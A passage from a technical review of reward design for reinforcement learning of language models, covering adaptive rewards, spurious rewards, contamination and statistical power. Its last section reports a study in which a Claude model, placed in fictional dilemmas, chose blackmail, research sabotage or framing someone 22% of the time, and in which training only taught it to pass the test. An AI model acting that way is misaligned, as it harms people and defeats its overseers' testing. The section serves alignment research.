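
The approach worked well between languages. A reward model trained on English preferences about legal advice was 60% accurate on Korean translations. DIAL raised this to 68%, almost matching the 69% of a model trained on Korean labels. It helped much less when the tasks differed. In a transfer from short argument fragments to whole student essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human grades from 0.508 to 0.556, but a model trained on graded essays reached 0.855.

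None of these experiments transferred preferences between academic subjects, which may be harder. Even if the representations of two domains overlap, good answers in one can still be matched with bad answers in the other. If short answers are better in the source domain and thorough ones are better in the target domain, DIAL could wrongly favor short answers in the target domain.

### Finding or writing a reward for each task

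*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5 choose a different scorer for each kind of task. The system starts with a library containing one general reward model.

1. GPT-5 reads the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether any tool in the library can score the answer properly.
2. If one can, GPT-5 selects it by its description.
3. If none can and the task needs a judgment of quality, GPT-5 searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for a suitable reward model with at most 10 billion parameters. It then downloads the model and writes the code to run it.
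4. If none can and the task has an objective test, GPT-5 considers up to five scoring schemes and writes a Python program for the best one. The program might compare final numbers, run unit tests or measure a translation's word overlap with the reference.
5. A check confirms that new code runs and that a downloaded model's description matches its documentation. Tools that pass join the library.
6. The chosen tool scores the answer, and GRPO updates the policy.

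If the search finds nothing suitable, the general reward model gives the score.

The check in step 5 is weak because it tests only whether a program returns a number for a simple input. Of the 118 programs GPT-5 wrote, 112 passed, but a program that passes can still reward wrong answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the system relies on what model developers write about their own models.

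Feng and colleagues trained two policies on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. The table compares RLAR with a scalar reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2), a generative one (Skywork-Critic), GPT-5 as a judge, and rewards the researchers designed by hand for each domain. The translation score is half word overlap and half GPT-5's rating. The average covers nine benchmarks, including four not shown.

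| Policy and reward | GSM8K | MATH | LeetCode | Translation | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 60.5 | 49.8 | 11.2 | 49.2 | 69.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama, scalar | 11.3 | 47.6 | 9.0 | 33.2 | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Llama, generative | 44.6 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 33.9 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| Llama, GPT-5 judge | 72.0 | 43.2 | 7.2 | 51.4 | 71.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama, designed by hand | 42.4 | 40.0 | 10.3 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 33.6 |
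| Llama, RLAR | 73.6 | 54.6 | 11.7 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.0 | 19.8 | 6.3 | 56.2 | 71.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen, scalar | 0.0 | 35.8 | 7.6 | 57.2 | 71.0 | 29.3 |
| Qwen, generative | 51.7 | 58.0 | 13.0 | 57.4 | 73.1 | 39.1 |
| Qwen, GPT-5 judge | 92.0 | 56.2 | 21.5 | 59.0 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen, designed by hand | 95.3 | 53.8 | 8.5 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen, RLAR | 93.7 | 59.8 | 23.3 | 58.8 | 74.8 | 47.2 |

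The paper reports overall improvements of 10.4% (3.9 points) for Llama and 61.9% (18.0 points) for Qwen, relative to each policy's average before training. RLAR leads the GPT-5 judge, the strongest alternative, by only 1.8 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen.

The Qwen baseline also looks too low. Before training, the policy averaged under 2% on AIME 2024 and 2025, while Liu and colleagues measured 24.9% for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning. Answer format may be part of the reason. The GSM8K prompts required the final answer after four hash marks, and the MATH prompts required it in a box. The policy trained with the scalar model put every answer in a box, so it scored zero on GSM8K whether or not its mathematics was right. GSM8K and MATH together account for 63% of RLAR's gain with Qwen, and some of that gain probably comes from better formatting.

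Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell by 18 points with the hand-designed reward, even though it directly rewarded correct final numbers. Training on the other domains may have interfered, or the run may have been unstable. Either way, a lead of one or two points in such a comparison is weak evidence.

It is also unclear how much the programs contributed. Removing them lowered the mathematics and code results considerably. But according to the paper's usage count, 96.4% of scoring calls went to reward models, and 52.5% went to a single Skywork model. The count may come from a different mixture of tasks, because the appendix describes essay and summarisation tasks that are absent from the main experiment.

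The evidence for RLAR's efficiency is stronger. Training with RLAR took 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours, compared with 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours with the GPT-5 judge.

In a separate test, GPT-5.1 chose among 50 reward models for each of about 400 RewardBench 2 questions. The models it chose were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 78.4% for a model chosen at random. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%. Averaging the scores of all 50 models gave only 51.5%, perhaps partly because the models score on different scales.

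### Mixing rewards on different scales

When each domain has its own scorer, differences in scale can also distort training. Suppose a batch contains one mathematics question, scored 0 or 1, and one chat question, scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The policy writes two good answers and two poor ones to each question. The table shows the advantage of good and poor answers, calculated in three ways.

| Calculation | Correct mathematics | Wrong mathematics | Better chat | Worse chat |
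|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Subtract the group mean | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Also divide by the group's standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch | +1.07 | −1.60 | +0.53 | 0 |

Dr. GRPO subtracts only the mean, so each mathematics answer has five times the influence of a chat answer. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes their influence equal. Normalising over the whole batch is the worst choice here, because the chat scorer's higher numbers raise the advantage of the poor chat answers to zero.

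Equal influence is not always desirable, because it also amplifies any noise in the chat scores. Saturation also shifts the balance during training. With eight answers per group and 90% accuracy, it removes 43% of the mathematics groups from the update. Chat scores rarely tie exactly, so in a batch with 100 questions from each domain, mathematics would supply only 57 of the 157 groups that still update the policy.

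A trainer can correct this by multiplying the advantages by a weight after normalisation, or by changing the number of questions from each domain. Multiplying the mathematics rewards by 2 changes nothing under GRPO, because normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which also doubles.

All the answers to one question also need the same scorer. RLAR's selector receives the policy's answer as well as the question, so in principle it could send two answers to a checker and two to a chat model. A correct answer that the checker scored 1 would then rank above an equally good one that the chat model scored 0.8.

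### Subjects where nothing can be checked

Choosing between scorers helps only if at least one of them is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which have no reference answer. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers were strongly confident.

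The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so doing well on those tests does not guarantee this kind of judgment.

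A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time or web access might raise both scores.

The 60% may even overstate how accurate Fable 5 would be in training. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those pairs are part of the 92, as they seem to be, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, which compare proposals for the same prompt, as reinforcement learning does. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers its prompt, which a policy could learn to exploit.

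Reliable human labels were also hard to obtain. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only an estimated 53% of the time. Discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it further. Anyone training a reward model for such a subject should first measure how often experts agree, because a model can learn little from labels that experts dispute.

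## Testing whether gains hold in other domains

Training a policy on one subject can improve its performance on other subjects, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Many comparisons of static and adaptive rewards cannot show which happened, because they test only the training subject. They also tend to give the adaptive reward more labels, so even if it does better on that subject, adaptation may not be the reason. A trial that addresses both problems needs to compare five rewards and test the policies both on the training subject and on others.

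### The five arms

An arm is a set of training runs with the same reward. Every arm starts from the same policy and uses the same questions, optimiser settings and number of steps. The accuracy figures below are invented for illustration.

| Arm | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | An answer checker | 61 |
| Static | A reward model frozen before policy training | 58 |
| Adaptive | The same reward model, updated during policy training | 63 |
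| All labels | The original reward model, trained once on every label from the adaptive arm, then frozen | 62 |
| Final version | The adaptive reward model as it stood at the end, frozen and used to train a fresh policy | 63 |

In this example, the adaptive arm scores 5 points higher than the static arm. The all-labels arm scores 4 points higher than the static arm, so most of the adaptive arm's lead comes from the extra labels, regardless of when the reward model receives them. Training against the final version of the reward model matches the adaptive arm's score. The updates produced a better reward model, but it didn't have to keep changing while a policy trained against it, so the developer could reuse it for the next policy.

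If a fresh policy trained on the final version instead scored well below the adaptive arm, changing the reward during training would matter. This could happen with a rubric that drops criteria as the policy masters them, since the fresh policy would never learn the dropped ones. For a changing rubric, the equivalent of the all-labels arm scores every answer against every criterion used at any point in the run.

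Comparison with the checker arm shows whether the reward model is worth the resources it requires, which is separate from whether adaptation helped. Here the full reward-model setup scores 2 points higher than a simple program.

The all-labels arm has an advantage because its labels cover answers that the adaptive policy wrote late in training, which nobody could have collected without the adaptive run. A developer who wants to avoid co-training needs a sixth arm, with the same number of labels on the starting policy's answers.

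The comparisons for Cooper, PRIME and EAPO lack both the all-labels and the final-version arm. Other studies leave out the frozen reward as well. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, add a bonus to the checker's verdict:

bonus = (perplexity of the answer alone − perplexity of the answer given the question) / perplexity of the answer alone

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If an answer has a perplexity of 4 on its own and 2 after the question, the bonus is 0.5. The current policy calculates both numbers, so the bonus adapts as the policy learns. With Qwen3-4B, the bonus raised average accuracy by 2.3 points over GRPO with the checker alone. The main comparison covers four base models and two rewards that penalise length. It has no arm in which a frozen copy of the starting policy calculates the bonus, so the gain could come from the bonus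 itself rather than from its adapting. All five tests are in mathematics, so they don't show whether the gain holds in other domains.

A full trial takes many training runs. Training can instead continue from one saved checkpoint, once with the old reward and once with the new, as in RARE's branch experiment. This takes less compute but measures only the effect of a single change.

### Choosing tests outside the training subject

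A domain used to test transfer should be absent from the training data of both the policy and the reward model. If the reward model was trained on legal questions, a policy trained on mathematics may improve at law because of what the reward model learned from those questions, and the improvement would be weak evidence of transfer.

Gains transfer much more easily to some subjects than to others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30.12 points in coding but lost 23.31 in others.

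These models differed in data and training method, so the researchers also trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate sets of 40,000 problems, after removing any overlap with the tests. Gains from training on mathematics carried over to code, and vice versa, but neither carried over to knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Gains from training on knowledge-heavy subjects carried over to mathematics and code, but not reliably to other knowledge-heavy subjects. Law is therefore a stricter test than code of whether the gains of a policy trained on mathematics hold in other domains.

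Even within mathematics, subject names can mislead about where gains will carry over. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, fine-tuned five base models on worked solutions that shared either the topic of the test problems or the method for solving them. In one design, the topics were probability and combinatorics, and the methods were invariants and double counting. Each set of solutions served once as the same-topic source and once as the same-method source, so differences in quality between the sets cancelled out. Sharing the method helped more than sharing the topic in all 40 comparisons.

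The experiment used fine-tuning on solutions, and reinforcement learning may transfer differently. Still, a geometry test is a weak check on a policy trained in number theory if both sets of questions rely on the pigeonhole principle. At least one test should share neither topic nor method with the training questions.

The scoring has to be independent of the rewards. Known answers or program tests are the safest choice, because even judge models from different families can accept the same persuasive mistakes. If only a judge model can score a task, it should come from a different family than the reward model, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

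The judge's criteria have to stay fixed throughout. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that develop together with the model they train. Such a rubric may be a good reward, but using it as a test would mean grading the experiment's arms by different criteria.

### Gains from rewards that contain no information

A policy can improve even when its reward says nothing about which answers are right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, studied when this happens. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for 300 steps on mathematics problems and, in separate runs, on logic puzzles. Each model trained with six rewards:

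- The correct reward gives 1 for a right final answer.
- The random reward ignores the answer.
- The incorrect reward favours wrong answers.
- The format reward checks only the layout.
- The majority-vote reward favours the most common answer in the group.
- The entropy reward favours answers of which the policy is confident.

The table shows accuracy on three of the eleven tests. SynLogic contains 35 types of logic puzzles. In Operation, which is part of the KOR-Bench benchmark, the model must apply newly defined mathematical operators.

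| Reward | Qwen: MATH500 | Qwen: Operation | Qwen: SynLogic | Llama: MATH500 | Llama: Operation | Llama: SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Incorrect | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| Format | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
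| Majority vote | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| Entropy | 70.8 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 0.8 |

On MATH500, random rewards gave Qwen 55% of the gain that correct rewards did, and the two rewards generated by the policy itself gave nearly all of it. On SynLogic, correct rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 41 points, while most of the other rewards had almost no effect. On BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks, correct rewards raised Qwen's score by 17.5 points, but random rewards lowered it by 12.5.

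Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the base model can already do the task. They call this "model-task alignment" and measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for a question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model that is right in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of only 0.13, but a pass@8 of 0.77. It can solve the problem but seldom does so on a given attempt. Almost any training that makes its better habits more frequent can then raise accuracy, whereas a model that rarely finds a solution needs a reward that recognises one.

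Two results fit this account poorly. Random rewards added 8.7 points for Qwen on SynLogic, although the researchers class it as a weak task for that model. They also class mathematics as weak for Llama, yet training with policy-generated rewards came within a point of training with correct ones on MATH500. Correct rewards added only 6.1 points there, however, which left little room for a gap.

A separate experiment suggests a better explanation for the Llama result, which is that the accuracy of the majority vote may predict the success of voting-based rewards more directly than pass@k does. The researchers trained each model for 30 steps on the unlabelled test questions, using the majority answer as the label. Llama's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 32.5% to 41.2%. Before this training, the majority answer among 16 attempts was right on 46.3% of the questions, so the vote was already more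 accurate than a single attempt. On SynLogic, the majority answer was right only 1.5% of the time, and Llama's accuracy stayed at 0.8%.

Policies trained with different rewards can also improve in different ways, even when their scores are similar. A measure of how often Qwen used code in its MATH500 answers fell from 89.1 to 12.4 with correct rewards but rose to 94.2 with random ones. Reading a sample of answers from each arm can reveal such a difference, which accuracy alone would not show.

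These results make Qwen on MATH500 a poor setting for judging a new reward. Training on a single question with correct rewards raised Qwen's accuracy there to 65.2%, compared with 71.0% for the full training set. A better test includes tasks on which the starting policy is weak but sometimes succeeds, and a short control run with random rewards. The adaptive reward has to beat both the random and the correct rewards, since almost any reward can improve on the starting policy.

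### Contaminated tests

Benchmark questions often appear in the text used to train language models, a problem known as contamination. In their survey of rewards for reasoning, Pan and colleagues treat contamination as a major reason why Qwen models improve under random or wrong rewards. Training may simply make a model more likely to give answers it has memorised.

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by showing each model the first part of a question and asking it to write the rest. Given 60% of the text, Qwen reproduced the remainder exactly for 21.2% of MATH500 questions and 33.7% of those from AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition. Llama's figures were 3.8% and 0%, and neither model completed any Operation questions.

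Since both models improved on Operation with random rewards, the researchers conclude that contamination is not the underlying cause. The result shows that such gains can occur without any sign of contamination. But in mathematics, Qwen has both strong ability and probable contamination, and the experiment cannot separate their contributions to its results. KOR-Bench's Counterfactual questions, the other uncontaminated task that the researchers class as strong, give less support to their conclusion. With the five rewards other than the correct one, Llama's accuracy on these questions changed by between −3.2 and +0.8 points.

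The completion test also has limits. Llama completed 17.8% of MATH500 questions when given 80% of the text, but some of those endings may have been short enough to guess. A model could also have seen a translated or reworded version of a question and be unable to reproduce the original exactly. A high completion rate is therefore a reason to suspect that a model has seen the benchmark, but a low rate does not rule it out.

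Contamination affects every trial arm that starts from the same policy, but not necessarily equally. A reward that mainly makes the policy more consistent could elicit more memorised answers, which would look like better reasoning. The reward model may also have been trained on the test questions, and may score a familiar answer correctly without being able to evaluate a new one.

Pan and colleagues describe several precautions, including unpublished problems, hidden answers and benchmarks that change over time. They also cite evidence that changing the numbers in GSM8K questions lowers models' scores. A practical way to compare rewards is to score old questions separately from ones written after the training cutoffs of both the policy and the reward model. If one reward leads only on the old questions, the lead probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. Later trials need another set of new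 questions, because newer models may have trained on the earlier set.

### How many problems a small gain requires

When two policies answer the same problems, the comparison should use the difference on each problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference as

standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of problems)

Suppose policies A and B each answer the same 500 problems once, and on 50 of them only one policy is right. The difference between their scores is +1 or −1 on each of those 50 problems and 0 on the other 450, so its variance is about 0.10. The standard error of the average difference is √(0.10 / 500), or 1.4 percentage points. If A is right on 28 of those 50 and B on the other 22, A leads by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to +4.0.

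Treating the two scores as unrelated would waste information. It would give a standard error of 3.1 points for policies that are each right about 60% of the time.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the number of problems must be

(1.96 + 0.84)² · variance of the differences / gain²

With 10% disagreement, this gives the following:

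| Gain to detect | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 490 |
| 2 points | 1,960 |
| 1 point | 7,850 |
| 0.5 points | 31,400 |

Cooper's 0.54-point margin over a fixed checker is therefore far too small to establish with a single pass through 500 problems.

The 10% figure is optimistic for many policies. Wang (2025) analysed more than a hundred thousand pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the variance of the differences is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. At 60% accuracy the variance is 0.24, and detecting a difference of half a point would take about 75,000 problems.

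Sampling several answers to each problem reduces the number of problems needed. Part of the variance comes from a policy answering the same problem differently each time, and averaging shrinks that part. The rest comes from the choice of problems, and only more problems can reduce it. On MATH500, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from the answers. If it is exactly half, 0.02 of a total variance of 0.10 comes from the choice of problems and 0.08 from the answers. With eight answers per problem, the total drops to 0.03, and detecting half a point takes about 9,400 problems instead of 31,400. With unlimited answers, it would still take about 6,300.

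Training curves can also give false confidence, because every point uses the same test questions. A steady lead over many checkpoints shows that the lead holds on those questions, but it may disappear on others. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which presents a collection of generated tasks, reports gains of 6.3 points in arithmetic and 11.7 in algebra on tasks left out of training, from three runs on the same 50 problems. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of problems, the difference between their scores on a single pass over 50 problems has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Repeating the runs reduces the noise from variation in the models' answers, but not the noise from the choice of problems.

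Related questions reduce the effective size of a test, because ten versions of a problem with different numbers provide less information than ten independent problems. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which the standard errors reported for typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

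None of this accounts for variation between training runs. A large test can show that one trained policy is better than another, but another run with the same reward might turn out differently. Suppose the scores of runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of 1 point. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between arms is 0.8 points, however many problems the test contains. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 4 runs per arm, and detecting half a point would take 63. Few developers can afford 63 runs per arm, so it is better to design a trial to detect gains of at least a point or two.

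Comparing groups of runs that use the same reward but different seeds checks the whole procedure. If these comparisons find significant differences more often than expected, the standard errors are too small.

Making many comparisons also raises the risk of false positives. Five arms form ten pairs, and testing each pair in six subjects gives 60 comparisons. At the 5% level, about three would look significant even if all the rewards were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. Holm's procedure, one of its methods, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, to count as significant. The correction is much milder if the researchers choose one or two main comparisons before training, such as the adaptive arm against the all-labels arm in mathematics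 and in law.

A claim that adaptation does no harm needs its own test. Suppose the adaptive arm scores 0.3 points lower than the static arm in law, with a standard error of 1.4. The difference is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from −3.1 to +2.5, so a loss of 3 points is still possible. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, and claim no harm only if the interval excludes any larger loss.

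### How much of a gain carries over

A simple measure of transfer is gain retention:

gain retention = gain outside the training subject / gain within it

A policy that gains 6 points in mathematics and 1.5 in law has a retention of 0.25. DeepScaleR, one of the models that Hu and colleagues tested, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other domains, a retention of about 0.33.

The ratio is much less precise than it looks. If both gains in the first example have a standard error of 1.4 points, the 95% interval for the retention runs roughly from −0.2 to 0.7. The interval widens as the gain in the training subject shrinks. A policy that gains half a point in both subjects has a perfect retention of 1, although both gains could be noise. Retention can also be high when both scores fall, since a policy that loses 1 point in mathematics and 2 in law has a retention of 2.

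In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) use a related measure, the Transferability Index. It is the average gain on tests in other subjects divided by the average gain on mathematics tests, with each gain first divided by the base model's score. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, either by reinforcement learning with a correctness reward or by imitating solutions from a larger model. The table compares the reinforcement learning run with one of the imitation runs, for which the larger model wrote the solutions without extended reasoning.

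| | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Transferability Index | – | +741.5 | +79.6 |

Reinforcement learning gave better results than imitation on three of the four tests, but its index is about a ninth as high. Imitation's index has a small denominator because the imitation run gained only 4.6 points on average in mathematics, compared with 26.2 for reinforcement learning. Its numerator is large mainly because of ACPBench, where the base model scored so low that the increase counts as a gain of nearly 550%. Without ACPBench, the indices would be about −25 for imitation and +15 for reinforcement learning.

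Even without the division by the base score, retention would still rank the worse policy first, at about 3.1 percentage points for imitation and 0.8 for reinforcement learning.

The jump on ACPBench may also reflect better answer formatting as much as better planning. Formatting could help explain why Huan and colleagues found much better transfer from reinforcement learning than Hu and colleagues did. Huan and colleagues started from a model with no instruction training, which has more to gain in every subject from learning to give a readable answer. Most of the models Hu and colleagues studied could already follow instructions before reinforcement learning.

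Retention is therefore useful only when reported with the gains and their standard errors. It is also a poor way to rank arms. Suppose training with a static reward model raises scores by 5 points in mathematics and 1.5 in law, while training with an adaptive one raises them by 6 and 1.5. The adaptive arm has lower retention (0.25 compared with 0.30), even though it is better in mathematics and no worse in law. Comparing the two arms' law scores directly is a better way to rank them on transfer.

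### Tests of alignment in the wider sense

The same problem arises when the aim is good conduct instead of correct answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's models. Its main test places a model in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

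The researchers first trained on cases like the test, using Claude to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and selecting about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning on these responses lowered the rate only to 15%. They then had the model write training responses with an instruction to think about things such as honesty and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses gave more ethical reasons for the same good choices, and the rate fell to about 3%. With a larger set of 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

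However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in a separate, automated audit covering a wider range of situations. The training had mostly taught the model to handle one kind of scenario. It also made the test less useful, since a low score was no longer strong evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

The gains from a different dataset did carry over. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model answers carefully, in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should act and why. These conversations look quite unlike the test because the model takes no action itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on the 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model trained on the advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misconduct.

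The two datasets differ in more than their scenarios, because Claude also reviewed and rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices on the main test was 19%, almost as high as before training. The quality of the reasons may therefore explain as much of the success as the training data's distance from the test. The experiments used fine-tuning on written examples. The researchers report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they did not compare static and adaptive rewards.

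Researchers comparing reward models have reason to keep some behavioral tests hidden from everyone who designs the reward. If developers revise a rubric whenever the policy fails a particular honesty test, that test becomes part of the training signal even if none of its questions enter the training data. Auditing every arm of the trial in different situations, before and after training, can show whether the policy became more honest or only learned to pass the test.
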